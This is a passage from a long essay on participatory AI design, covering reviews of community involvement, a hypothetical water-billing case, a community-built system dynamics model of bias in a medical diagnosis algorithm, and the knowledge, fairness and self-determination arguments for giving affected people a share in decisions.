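Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of the papers. Many wanted to give participants more influence but lacked the time, money or permission. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing. That may be true if the two hours improve the product, but it is less convincing if the company then uses them to claim that the community approved it.

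*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and reached a similar conclusion, though the two reviews probably covered many of the same projects. Most of the work informed or consulted participants, and little of it made them partners or delegated control to them. The review also found that researchers often wrote in ways that made it hard to tell how much power participants had, so published papers are a poor guide to some projects.

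A newer collection, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), catalogued 131 participatory AI projects. It included only projects whose public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions, which kept out many of the weak projects that the other reviews had counted. Its figures look much more encouraging than theirs, with 39 projects classed as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only 6 as public consultation. Mushkani warns against reading these figures as estimates of how common each type is.

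The catalogue is consistent with Delgado and colleagues in one respect, which is that participants are seldom involved in model development. They had a role in it in only 9 of the 131 projects, compared with 85 for problem formulation. CBSD does not by itself fill this gap, because its participants build a causal model of the problem, while Mushkani's category concerns the AI system itself. Residents could have complete control over the causal model and still have none over the AI system.

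### Six questions about a project

An appendix to *Power to the People?* lists 17 questions for people planning a participatory project, including how participants experience it and what efforts will go into building trust. A shorter list is enough to tell partners from informants if each question is about a decision someone has to make.

1. Who chooses the problem? The choice of reference mode limits everything that follows, and it includes the option of not building a product.
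2. Who can change the model? This covers the diagram, the simulation and any machine learning system based on them, because a sleight of hand can happen between any two.
3. Who interprets it? As with the longer loans, a policy can look good on one graph and bad on another.
4. Who gets paid or credited? Workshops take skill and time, and only some people can afford to give them away.
5. Who owns it? The owner can copy the model, sell it or combine it with other data.
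6. Who can stop its use? An early say in the design counts for little if the company can later put the model to a new purpose.

Project teams tend to neglect the last question. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines. It reports that even highly participatory projects often dissolve at launch, and control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. It distinguishes consultation, which gathers views for someone else's decision, from authority that binds the people running the system.

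Partners share these decisions, while informants contribute to some of them only when another party allows it. Residents could share decisions without attending every meeting, for example by holding a veto over a few important ones and leaving the daily work to people they trust. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees dismissed full participation as impossible because participants would have to come to the office and make every decision with the team, but a veto would not require this.

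### One project run in two ways

In a hypothetical project, a water company wants to predict which households will fall behind on their bills so that it can offer them payment plans. It invites 20 residents of a poor district to four workshops, where they draw a reinforcing loop in which missed payments lead to late fees, late fees increase debts, and larger debts lead to more missed payments. The project could treat the residents as partners or as informants, with the same facilitator, workshops and finished diagram in either case.

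| Question | Residents as informants | Residents as partners |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The company chose unpaid bills before the first workshop | Both sides agree to study disconnections as well as unpaid bills |
| Who can change the model? | Company analysts | Either side can propose changes, but both must agree to them |
| Who interprets it? | Analysts, in a report to managers | Both sides, and residents can publish a dissenting view |
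| Who gets paid or credited? | Analysts get a salary and their names on the report, and residents get lunch | Residents get an hourly fee and choose whether the report names them |
| Who owns it? | The company | A residents' association, which licenses it to the company for payment plans |
| Who can stop its use? | The company | The company or the association |

The workshops look the same whether the residents are partners or informants. The difference appears afterwards, when an analyst decides to treat late fees as a fixed cost because the company has no plans to lower them. This breaks the residents' feedback loop, so the simulation can no longer show that lower fees would reduce missed payments. The residents would have to approve the change if they were partners, but might never hear about it if they were informants.

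A year later, a manager suggests using the predictions to decide which households to disconnect first. In the informant version, the company can do this without asking anyone outside, while in the partner version the association can refuse. A refusal would not fully protect the district, because the company could train another system on its own billing records, and its analysts would remember what they heard in the workshops.

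Most real projects would have mixed answers to these questions, and adding them up into a score would be misleading. A company could pay residents well and print all their names in the report while making every other decision itself. The credit might even make things worse, because it could suggest that the residents endorsed a model they could not change. The first three questions matter most if the fear is that the model will be wrong, and the last two matter more if the fear is that someone will misuse an accurate model.

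The table also treats "residents" as a single group with the same interests. Suppose homeowners run the association and the company mostly disconnects tenants. The association could then answer every question as a partner while the tenants remained informants. Birhane and colleagues warn that the word "community" can hide differences in power, and Hovmand calls deciding who belongs to a community an act of power. He wants communities to make that decision, but this leaves open who within a community makes it. Anyone using the six questions should therefore ask them about the association as well as the company.

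### Capacity and control

CBSD aims to make people better able to model their own problems. Hovmand writes that the goal of a project is often more to increase a community's awareness, capacity and motivation for the next one than to build a model.

A community can gain this capacity without gaining control, though the two are easy to confuse. In a later version of their paper, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) still place community capacity building under participation as justice. Suppose, though, that the water company also taught its informants to build simulations, and some became good enough to run the workshops. The project would pass Hovmand's test, because people who began as sources of information would now be helping to develop the model. But the company would still own the model and could use it to plan disconnections.

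Masakhane is a community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries that works on machine translation for African languages. According to Birhane and colleagues, its members voted on meeting agendas, gathered and annotated the data, built the models and evaluated the results. They produced 46 benchmarks covering 39 African languages. Members had both the skills and the power to run their own project. Yet Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with more data and computing power could profit from the shared datasets and tools and give little back.

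Māori speakers in New Zealand, by contrast, kept control of their language data. Over ten days in 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to give outside companies the recordings and insisted that any technology built from them directly benefit Māori people. Their technical skill made the data useful, but they could control its use because they kept the recordings.

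A community can also have control without much capacity. If nobody in the residents' association can read the equations, its members have to trust a modeller to tell them that fixing the late fees breaks their loop. They would still have a veto, but they might not know when to use it. Hovmand ends his modelling cycle by transferring ownership of the model to participants, and his emphasis on training makes sense as a way to help them exercise that ownership.

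Capacity can also help people win control. Residents who understand simulation can expose a trick, publish a rival model and campaign for a different policy, as Hovmand hopes they will. This works only if the company has some reason to listen. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds such a reason in the early history of participatory design, when Scandinavian researchers worked with trade unions on workplace technology. One project, UTOPIA, produced a legal agreement that a union was strong enough to enforce. The union's authority was independent of the employer, who could not take it away when the workshops ended. The water company's residents would need a similar source of strength, such as a regulator that requires their consent or a contract that the company cannot cancel on its own.

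## The health diagnosis model built with Data for Black Lives participants

The best-documented use of CBSD on a machine learning problem took place over four video calls, which people joined when they could. No union or regulator backed it. Kuhlberg and colleagues describe the calls and the resulting simulation, which concerns software that helps doctors diagnose an illness. Unlike the lending model, this simulation had people from outside the research team working on it while it could still change.

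### From a workshop to four calls

Data for Black Lives is a group of activists, organisers and engineers who want to use data science to improve Black people's lives. Its second conference, at MIT in January 2019, drew more than 400 people. Google was the lead sponsor and also paid for a workshop on system dynamics, according to *Exploring System Dynamics, inclusive ML and societal impact*, an interview with two Google employees (Jean-Baptiste, 2019). One of them, Donald Martin, was first author on both 2020 papers that proposed CBSD for machine learning. He had attended the first conference and thought people there could use a method for analysing the problems they worked on.

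Martin's team asked community organisers for advice and concluded that the workshop's teachers should have the same lived experience as the people they taught. Google therefore hosted a "learning lab" in November 2018 for about 15 people, including some of its own staff, who then planned and ran the workshop two months later. Seventy people attended the workshop, where ten community facilitators led small groups through modelling exercises on the racial wealth gap in the United States. Participants could return the next day for more practice and an introduction to simulation.

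Discussions at the two sessions led to monthly calls on racial bias in medical AI, which were also meant to teach participants to use system dynamics in their own work. The modelling ran from September 2019 to January 2020 and included four 90-minute community calls. A Black woman, a White woman and a White man organised the calls. Two of them had practised and taught system dynamics for several years, while the third had known it for less than a year. One of the three was an expert on racial disparities in health.

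Two to six participants joined each call. One person joined all four calls, and the others joined one to three. Kuhlberg and colleagues count eight participants, although their acknowledgements thank nine. The participants worked in education, environmental justice, youth development, government, public health and technology. Two of the people thanked had also attended the learning lab in 2018, so at least some people stayed involved for more than a year.

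The organisers set an agenda in advance only for the first call. They opened that call with a causal loop diagram based on news stories about biased medical algorithms and invited criticism. They introduced stocks and flows on the second call, showed a working simulation on the third, and presented policy tests on the fourth. Participants could also comment on a discussion board between calls.

The organisers did most of the building on their own, in separate 90-minute sessions. One of them shared a screen while all three chose the stocks, equations and starting values together. They found this faster than their usual practice, in which modellers take turns working on a model and meet occasionally to check it. Because the participants were not in these sessions, they saw each version only after the organisers had finished it.

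### What the participants changed

The organisers' first reference mode was the algorithm's accuracy in detecting an illness, which was how most news stories framed the problem. On the first call, participants replaced it with the share of people developing the illness who receive effective treatment. Even if an algorithm detected every case, this share could stay low, because a patient with a correct diagnosis may have no insurance or wait months for an appointment.

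Early versions of the model contained little except one loop for training the algorithm and another linking screening to trust. Kuhlberg and colleagues write that the question became "Where are the people?" Once treatment was the outcome to explain, the model needed to follow patients from their first symptoms to recovery or death.

A comment on the discussion board led to the second change. Participants pointed out that a false positive, which tells a healthy person they are ill, may not have the same effect as a false negative, which tells an ill person they are healthy. They thought the difference mattered especially where racial bias was involved. The organisers separated the two before the next call. The finished model follows people with false negatives in detail but leaves out false positives, even though these can lead to needless tests and treatment and could also damage trust.

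The third change concerned trust. When the organisers explained accumulation by comparing a stock to a bathtub, participants began to talk about historical trauma and how much control people have over what flows into and out of a community's memory. In response, the organisers gave the model separate stocks for remembered deaths and remembered good experiences, both of which affect trust, rather than using a single stock of trust that rose and fell with the algorithm's performance.

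Researchers had studied Black Americans' distrust of medicine for years, and Kuhlberg and colleagues cite some of that work. So an expert could have added a trust variable without holding any calls. The participants supplied a more specific causal theory, in which good and bad experiences accumulate separately and people forget the bad ones more slowly.

The group also chose to model a general illness instead of a particular one. This let people with different experiences contribute and prompted discussion of how the model might differ between diseases. But it left the organisers with no disease records to compare the simulation with.

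### Patients, memories and training data

The first of the model's three sectors covers screening and treatment. People who have the illness begin in an unscreened stock, which they leave by seeking care or by dying. Those who seek care are screened and receive either a correct diagnosis or a false negative.

People with a correct diagnosis start treatment at a rate that depends on their trust in medical care, their insurance and the availability of treatment. Those with a false negative get sicker. Some of them question the result and come back, and the share who do so rises with trust. Their treatment starts late and is less likely to work.

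The description of treatment matches the form of the repayment and default equations in the lending model. If N people are in treatment, treatment lasts T years and it succeeds with probability s, then

successful treatments per year = N · s / T

deaths in treatment per year = N · (1 − s) / T

The second sector contains the memories. Each successful treatment adds to the stock of good experiences, and each death that people blame on failed medical care adds to the stock of remembered deaths. Both stocks drain as people forget. Participants felt, from their own lives, that people remember bad events longer, so the organisers made deaths take twice as long to forget as good experiences, normally ten years instead of five.

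Trust depends on good experiences as a share of everything remembered. Suppose that people forget a fixed fraction of each stock every year, and that there are g successful treatments and d deaths a year. In the long run the stocks settle at 5g and 10d, and the share of good memories is

5g / (5g + 10d)

If a community sees equal numbers of successes and deaths, only a third of its memories are good, and it needs two successes for every death to reach one half. A hospital that judged itself by its yearly results would therefore expect more trust than it gets. The size of that gap depends heavily on the organisers' choice of a two-to-one ratio.

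The third sector represents the algorithm. Screening can supply training samples, and more samples raise the algorithm's performance, which runs from 0 (it detects nobody who is ill) to 1 (it detects everyone who is ill). The model also sets a ceiling on performance that more data of the same kind cannot raise, because a medical test may be a less reliable sign of illness in some groups than in others.

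Kuhlberg and colleagues count four main reinforcing loops and describe three of them in the text. A balancing loop works against them.

Reinforcing (R1): trust → (+) treatment → (+) good experiences → (+) trust

Reinforcing (R2): trust → (+) screening → (+) illness found → (+) good experiences → (+) trust

Reinforcing (R4): trust → (+) second opinions after a missed diagnosis → (+) treatment → (+) trust

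Balancing (B1): trust → (+) screening → (+) missed diagnoses → (+) deaths → (−) trust

If people lose trust, fewer of them seek care, fewer recover, and the community has fewer good experiences to remember. The balancing loop limits any improvement because screening more people with the same algorithm also produces more false negatives.

The organisers then ran these sectors for two groups, Black Americans and White Americans, with different numbers for each. Black Americans began with less insurance, less access to treatment, lower trust and more remembered deaths. The last two differences reflect a history that includes the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the case of Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman whose cancer cells researchers took and used without her consent. The group agreed that such events had not affected all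 Americans' trust. They thought a White American might know just as much about Tuskegee without considering it when deciding whether to trust a doctor.

### Three policies over 20 years

Each simulation covered 20 years, and each policy began in year 5. The first policy, an outreach campaign that raised the screening rate by 15%, increased the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2%. Trust rose by half a percentage point among Black Americans and did not change among White Americans.

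The gain was small because the campaign changed nothing else. The algorithm missed the same proportion of the people it screened, and treatment was as hard to get as before. Some of the additional people screened received false negatives and later died, and their deaths added to the memories that lower trust.

The second policy was a publicity campaign about successful treatment, which the organisers represented by having people remember good experiences for eight years instead of five. Treatment rose only slightly more than it had with extra screening, but trust rose much more. The benefits of extra screening had levelled off by the end of the simulation, while those of the publicity campaign were still growing. When the organisers ran the model for another 20 years, the publicity campaign kept its advantage, with 5% more Black Americans treated.

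The equation for remembered experiences helps explain this. If people remember good experiences for eight years instead of five, the long-run stock of good memories increases by 60%, provided the number of successful treatments doesn't change. With equal numbers of successes and deaths, the share of good memories would rise from 33% to 44% without any improvement in care. In the model this saves lives, because people who trust doctors get treated. But the campaign would work in the same way for a hospital that deserved its patients' distrust, and such a hospital could use the finding to avoid improving.

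The two campaigns are also hard to compare, since a 15% rise in screening and a 60% rise in the time people remember good experiences differ in size and cost. The organisers could have made either campaign look better by choosing a larger number. The difference in the shape of the curves is more informative, because it arises from one campaign acting directly on trust while the other hardly affects it.

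The third policy was to keep collecting training data at every screening, which adds another reinforcing loop. More data makes the algorithm more accurate, so fewer people die, trust rises, more people come for screening, and the developers get still more data. Collection continues until the algorithm seems to perform acceptably, which adds a balancing loop.

The organisers tried two rules for when to stop collecting data. Under the first, developers collected data from everyone until the algorithm's average performance across Black and White Americans seemed acceptable. Under the second, they stopped collecting data from each group once the algorithm seemed to work well enough for that group. Both rules increased the share of people treated. The averaging rule did better, although one might expect the separate rule to be fairer because it would direct effort to whichever group the algorithm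 served worse. Under both rules, the algorithm worked better for White Americans but appeared to work better for Black Americans.

None of the three policies expanded insurance or made treatment easier to get. The organisers could have changed both inputs, and participants had chosen treatment as the outcome to explain. The simulation supports the conclusion that a better algorithm alone has limited effects, but it does not show how much improving treatment would have helped.

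### Why the worse algorithm looked better

Developers learn that their algorithm missed someone only if that person later gets a correct diagnosis. In the model, Black Americans have less trust in medical care, so fewer of those who receive a false negative come back. The missed diagnoses of those who don't come back stay hidden, and the algorithm looks more accurate than it is.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 people with the illness are screened in each group, and developers calculate accuracy by dividing the cases found at screening by all the cases they ever hear about.

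| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 800 | 700 |
| Missed | 200 | 300 |
| Missed, but later return and get a correct diagnosis | 160 | 90 |
| Actual share found | 80% | 70% |
| Apparent share found | 83.3% (800 of 960) | 88.6% (700 of 790) |

The algorithm misses 100 more Black patients than White patients, yet it appears about five percentage points more accurate for Black patients. At these detection rates, if 80% of missed White patients return, the algorithm wrongly appears more accurate for Black patients whenever fewer than about 47% of missed Black patients return.

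The same numbers show why the averaging rule did better. If developers wanted an apparent accuracy of 87%, under the separate rule they would stop collecting data from Black patients at once, since 88.6% already passes, but continue collecting it from White patients. Under the averaging rule they would continue with both groups, because the simple average is 86%.

This result complicates the usual advice to check an algorithm's performance separately for each group. In their discussion, Kuhlberg and colleagues warn against focusing on overall performance at the expense of subgroups, but in their simulation the overall figure led to the better decision. Separate figures help only if developers find missed cases equally well in every group. They could do this by following up a random sample of people with negative results instead of waiting for patients to return.

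The extra screening policy produced a temporary version of the same error. Diagnoses jumped when screening increased, so a developer who checked soon after the campaign would have thought the algorithm had improved. As missed patients began to show symptoms, its apparent performance fell to slightly below where it had started.

In the model, someone who dies without a correct diagnosis adds to the community's memory of deaths but may never appear in the algorithm's record. Families and neighbours may therefore know about cases that the hospital's database lacks and the developers never count. This is one of the better arguments for asking a community about a medical algorithm.

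The simulation assumes from the start that the algorithm performs worse for Black Americans, so it is not evidence that real algorithms do. Later research gives the assumption some support. In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested a model that estimates whether a spot on a lung scan is cancerous. At a setting that correctly cleared 90% of the scans without cancer, it detected 69% of the cancers in White participants and 39% of those in Black participants. Only 28 of the cancerous scans came from Black participants, so the 39% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 23% to 59%). Differences in the clinical risk factors the researchers could check did not explain the gap.

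Hidden cases also distort the data that developers train on. Many developers count patients as healthy if they never had a diagnostic test. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same risk, more of the first group's illness goes unrecorded. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) calls this problem disparate censorship.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), compared the testing of Black and White patients in emergency departments at two American teaching hospitals. The researchers matched patients by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, White patients were more likely than Black patients to have a complete blood count (63.0% against 61.3%) and a blood culture, which detects serious infections (10.3% against 9.5%), but less likely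 to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage (17.2% against 19.3%). Results at the Michigan hospital were similar.

These gaps are small, and they concern who gets tested, while the simulation concerns who returns after a wrong result. They show that hospital records can miss illness more often in some groups than in others, but nobody has yet shown that the simulation's full reversal occurs with a real diagnostic algorithm.

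### How much weight the model can bear

Kuhlberg and colleagues used published data for the parameters where they could, including the disparities in insurance and access to treatment. They used their judgement for others, such as how long people take to forget a death. They acknowledge that the model's behaviour is sensitive to how they represented trust, and they do not recommend their version as a standard. They report no sensitivity analysis, so readers cannot tell how much the results would change if people forgot deaths and good experiences at the same speed.

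They also had no historical trend for a general illness that the model could reproduce. They started the simulation in equilibrium, with every stock steady until a policy disturbed it. This makes the effect of each policy easy to see, but it removes the usual check of comparing a model's output with a reference mode.

Better data might not have solved the problem. Kuhlberg and colleagues point out that the records a modeller would use to test a theory of structural racism are themselves products of that racism. If missed illness makes an algorithm look good, a model that reproduced the hospital's records could reproduce the error. This is a good reason to consult people whose experience the records leave out, but parts of the model could still be tested. A hospital could actively follow up Black and White patients after a false negative, measure how many in each group return, and ask them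 why they did or did not come back.

The training policy optimistically assumes that developers keep measuring their algorithm after hospitals start using it and have a reason to improve it. Kuhlberg and colleagues doubt that this is common. They think it is more realistic to assume that developers bring an algorithm up to a fixed standard and then leave it in use until something better replaces it. They therefore present the feedback loop as a possible future design, though even with that design the algorithm worked better for White Americans.

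The eight participants, most of whom missed at least one call, cannot represent Black Americans' experience of health care. They had volunteered after attending a workshop at a conference on data and racial justice. The organisers did not record their race, so it is unclear how many were describing their own experience of anti-Black racism in medicine. Kuhlberg and colleagues thought the small groups helped people to talk openly and that discussion on larger video calls might have had less depth. That is plausible, but if the method depends on small groups, it is harder to use where a company needs to hear from many kinds of patient.

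No similar team modelled the same problem without participants for comparison, so it is unclear how much the calls contributed. The strongest evidence that participation mattered is that the organisers' first version focused on accuracy, and they changed the focus to treatment after the first call. Participants changed how the organisers formulated the problem, but no company used the new formulation to choose a target variable, and no hospital changed its software because of it.

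There is also little evidence on whether CBSD built capacity, as it is supposed to. The learning lab's members went from learning the method to teaching it within two months, which is the sort of progress Hovmand looks for. For the later calls, Kuhlberg and colleagues report that the organisers improved their own modelling skills, but not whether any participant went on to build a model.

### Partners in defining the problem

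Of the six questions that separate partners from informants, participants had most influence over the first two, choosing the problem and changing the model. They replaced the outcome the model was meant to explain, and their objections altered its structure, although the organisers decided how to turn each objection into equations. Participants discussed the policy results on the last call, but four researchers, one of them at Google, wrote the paper. It acknowledges the participants by name but lists none as an author. Ballard, a co-author, consulted for Google on the learning lab from 2018 to 2020, according to Ballard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), while the paper mentions no payment to participants. The organisers shared recordings with anyone who had expressed interest, and the web page for Data for Black Lives' *Consentful Tech Curriculum* also lists the paper. But readers have to ask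 the authors for the model's full documentation, and the paper describes no arrangement for participants to own the model or stop its use. This falls short of a standard that two of the paper's authors set the same year in a conference talk, *Practice reflections on engaging communities for social change with system dynamics*, which called for communities to own both the problem and the methods. Martin told Jean-Baptiste in 2019 that community models could supply "user need data" to product managers, and Martin (2023), in *Using societal context knowledge to foster the responsible application of AI*, presented trust as the key lever for increasing screening and therefore data.

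## Why partnership might be owed, and the objections

A company can collect "user need data" from a community without sharing any decisions with it. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on why the company might owe people a partnership. People affected by a system may know things that its developers do not. A company that uses their knowledge may take unfair advantage of them. They may also be entitled to a say in decisions that shape their lives. Writers on participation often fail to separate these reasons, although a company would have to do something different to satisfy each one.

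### Knowledge that outsiders lack

Martin and colleagues appeal mostly to knowledge. They think that equal participation by Black patients would probably have averted the health-care algorithm's bias. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who live with a problem know about some of its causes that outsiders miss.
2. A system built without knowledge of those causes is more likely to treat people unfairly.
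3. Developers can learn about the causes by involving the people who know them.
4. Developers should therefore involve those people when they formulate the problem.

Standpoint theory gives the first premise some philosophical support. Sandra Harding, one of its best-known defenders, argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that people's social position affects what they notice and which questions occur to them. A hospital manager can do the job well without knowing that a patient needs two buses and an unpaid afternoon off work to see a doctor. The patient has to know this and also learn how the hospital works.

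Harding recommended that research start from the lives of marginalised people, because this exposes assumptions that researchers share and so never question. For example, a team whose members all have insurance and a car may assume that sick people go to the doctor. Harding did not claim that marginalised people are always right about their situation, and she thought that people who are not marginalised could also do this kind of research. Her theory therefore gives developers a reason to learn from patients, but does not by itself entitle patients to control what the developers do next.

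An obvious objection is that experience does not prove causation. A woman who stopped seeing doctors after a wrong diagnosis can say why she stopped, though she may be wrong even about that. She cannot know from her own experience whether distrust keeps more people away than cost does. Martin and colleagues cite psychological research on how people infer causes from intuitive theories shaped by their experience and biases. They use it to criticise product teams, but it also applies to patients.

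Defenders can reply that experience only has to suggest causes that researchers might overlook and can then test. This is a good reply if somebody can collect the data. Otherwise, the patient and the developer are both relying on untested theories, and appealing to what they know cannot settle whose theory to use.

Good, paid consultation may be enough to satisfy the knowledge argument if it starts early and lets participants check how the modellers interpreted their contributions. Martin and colleagues add that people can represent their causal theories more accurately once they can use system dynamics themselves, so there is reason to train them too. But the aim is still to get the causes right, so on this argument participants gain no claim to own the finished model or veto its use, unless they would otherwise keep what they know to themselves.

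### What studies of group modelling have measured

According to the knowledge argument, involving people leads to better models and better decisions, a claim that can be tested. Most of the evidence concerns group model building, the older practice from which CBSD developed. *Group model building effectiveness* (2002) reviewed 107 cases but drew only preliminary conclusions, because researchers had described and assessed their projects in such different ways.

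*Group Model Building*, an earlier conference paper by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, covers 81 cases. Apart from students, most participants were managers, and eleven of the projects took place in oil companies. Participants reportedly gained insight into the problem in 67 of the 71 cases where this was assessed. However, more than three-quarters of the studies relied largely on what clients said, individually or in group discussions.

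Only two studies used objective measures, and both found a significant gain in insight. Agreement was harder to achieve. In one study, participants' views of the problem did not converge significantly. In the other, they agreed more about goals but not about strategies. Rouwette and colleagues warn that researchers seldom publish failures, and that consultants and clients may play down bad results to save face.

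Even a real gain in insight would not show that a model was correct, since participants can learn a model well and agree on it while it leaves out something important. Rouwette and colleagues also recorded whether participants felt committed to the results, and they reportedly did in 27 of the 30 cases with information on this. Commitment is useful to a manager who wants staff to carry out a plan, but it is not evidence that the plan is good.

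One project in the collection dealt with a politically sensitive issue and failed on almost every measure, producing no insight, commitment, consensus or change. A single case is weak evidence, but the problems of marginalised communities are often politically sensitive too, so results from oil companies may not apply to them.

Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, found at least 45 quantitative studies published since 1987. These gave the most support for effects on participants' behaviour and learning. Scott and colleagues also found some evidence that group model building improved communication and consensus more than ordinary facilitation did, but nobody had compared it with other methods of structuring a problem. They asked for more studies in real settings and for objective measures alongside surveys.

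Direct comparisons have given mixed results. *Group model building wins* compared two groups in Las Vegas, one using group model building and the other ordinary facilitation, and strongly favoured group model building. But with only one group per method, differences between the people could explain the result. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* compared 13 groups that used the method with 13 that did not, and its preliminary results favoured neither.

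McCardle‐Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, came closer to testing the knowledge argument, because they asked whether a diagram helps people pool what they know. Each participant played a manager at the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine, and had private information that the group needed to choose a good policy. Some participants drew a causal loop diagram, some received a finished one, and a control group received only the minutes of a meeting. In a fourth version, participants received both the finished diagram and all the information.

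Using a diagram did not make participants attach more importance to the critical information, understand the system better or feel more confident. This is discouraging for the method. But the researchers supplied all the information, so the experiment did not test what people learn from living with a problem.

Evidence on CBSD itself is more limited. *Success of community-based system dynamics in prevention interventions* (Felmingham, Backholer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 articles on public health projects. All 34 reported benefits, but only 16 measured success with a specific tool, and 10 of those used interviews or surveys.

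WHO STOPS, a trial that aimed to prevent obesity among primary school children in the Australian state of Victoria, comes closest to a proper test. Researchers randomly assigned ten communities to receive the programme or act as controls. They trained community members in CBSD, and the communities used it to choose what to do. *Comprehensive application of a systems approach to obesity prevention* reports that children's average body mass index score fell during the first two years and then rose, while it stayed the same in the control communities. According to *System approaches to childhood obesity prevention*, children also ate less takeaway food and had a better quality of life over four years. A cost analysis, *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies*, found no effect on the body mass index score and put the cost to government at 314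 Australian dollars per pupil.

The trial compared communities that had the programme with communities that did not, so even a clear success could have come from extra money and attention rather than from what residents knew about the causes of obesity.

The health-care algorithm is an awkward example for the knowledge argument, because Obermeyer and colleagues found its bias, and reduced it in a test, without any community modelling. They could also cite earlier research on the barriers that keep Black patients from care, so the developers might have avoided the mistake by reading it. Still, patients could have raised the problem before the software was in wide use.

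All this supports asking people early, but it does not yet show that building a model with them works better than interviewing them carefully and paying them for their time.

### A fair return for what people know

Careful interviews could still wrong people if the company gave them too little in return. The argument from fairness can be put like this:

1. Participants give a company knowledge, time and effort from which it expects to profit.
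2. They are often in a weak position to bargain, because they need the service or have no other way to influence it.
3. Using that weakness to get their contributions without a fair return exploits them.
4. The company therefore owes them a fair return.

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, and that this can happen even when they agree and end up better off. A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that residents came willingly and enjoyed the workshop. Wertheimer suggested judging fairness by the price people would agree on in a competitive market. That test is hard to apply here, because usually only one company is seeking what a community knows about unpaid bills.

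Nora Berenstain described a narrower wrong in *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), in which privileged people make marginalised people educate them about oppression. This work is usually unpaid, unacknowledged and upsetting. Marginalised people risk seeming hostile if they refuse, and are often disbelieved if they comply. Paid volunteers at a workshop are under less pressure. The description better fits a lone Black employee whose colleagues keep asking whether their product is racist, and a company might rely on that employee to avoid paying for a workshop.

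Working out a fair return is difficult even for careful researchers. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, worked with activists and journalists to label news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. They did not pay people for a large introductory workshop. Later, they paid participants $60 for a preparatory meeting and a workshop, or $100 if they also led discussions. People who continued labelling at home received $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five articles. Pay per article therefore fell from $40 for someone who labelled one to at most $3.17 for someone who labelled 60.

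Gao and colleagues considered asking participants how to set these rates but decided against it because budgets and payment systems would have left participants little influence. Feedback on the payments was largely positive, although participants also wanted training, mentoring and public recognition. The payments may well have been fair, but the researchers alone set them, so people can receive a fair return without sharing control.

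A fair return for what people tell a company is harder to set when nobody knows how the company will later use it. A single fee cannot easily cover a use that neither side foresaw, so fairness might require another payment or a new agreement. It would still not require the company to give those people a say in its other decisions.

### The burden of taking part

Money cannot make up for every burden of taking part, such as the distress of reading about killings. Gao and colleagues tried to ease this distress by encouraging breaks, setting up a group chat and holding a weekly video call. Some participants found that working together turned their grief and anger into useful criticism of the articles. Even so, only 28 of the 79 people who took part at some stage went on to label articles at home. Gao and colleagues concluded that more participation is not always better and that people should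 choose how much they do.

Modelling also takes time. Rouwette and colleagues tentatively estimate that a full simulation takes at least 13 to 18 hours per person, or 260 to 360 hours for a group of 20 residents. Managers can presumably do this as part of their jobs, but a patient with several chronic illnesses has to fit it in between appointments. The four calls on health diagnosis required only six hours, but the organisers built most of the model.

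Community groups carry some of the burden too. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants and interviewed five researchers who had done such work. One interviewee said that researchers need to consider whether a group has the capacity to take part, and that the group needs to be paid for coordinating the work as well as for its members' time.

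Johannes Himmelreich, in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), objects that participation uses so many resources that it can create injustices of its own. People with little time or money are least able to take part, so those with the most at stake may have the least influence.

Organisers can reduce the burden by paying people, offering smaller roles and not asking questions that published research already answers. These remedies help more with money and time than with distress. The burden is also a reason to let people choose someone to act for them, since people who are too busy to take part may still want to be represented, just as a worker who is too busy for union meetings may still want a union.

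### A say in the decision

Union members do not have to know more than their employer in order to claim a say in their working conditions. A similar argument applies to machine learning:

1. People are entitled to a say in decisions that strongly affect their lives.
2. Choosing what a machine learning system predicts can be such a decision, for example when it affects who gets extra medical care.
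3. Having a say means having some power over the result, because a company can ignore advice.
4. People whom such a system strongly affects are therefore entitled to share in decisions about it.

The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a version of the first premise, applied to governments, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), and called it the principle of affected interests. The principle does not depend on who knows more. For example, a patient may refuse an operation that the surgeon understands far better, because it is the patient's body.

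Some choices in problem formulation are also about values. Martin and colleagues want affected people to help define what fairness means in each setting, which experts can't settle by measurement. In the health-care programme, choosing patients by cost would help different people than choosing them by illness, and data on who gains under each target can't settle who should.

A hospital might interview patients at length, pay them well and correct its model wherever they find a mistake, then choose the target that saves the most money over their objections. It would have learned what they know and given them a fair return. If it still wronged them, it did so by making the decision alone, and only the argument from self-determination explains why that matters.

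Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle behind this argument, taken literally, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Limiting it to people who are strongly affected helps, but several groups would still have a claim. If a care programme has a fixed number of places, a new target brings some patients in and pushes others out, and those who lose a place have interests too. The argument therefore supports giving a community a share in the decision more clearly than giving it complete control.

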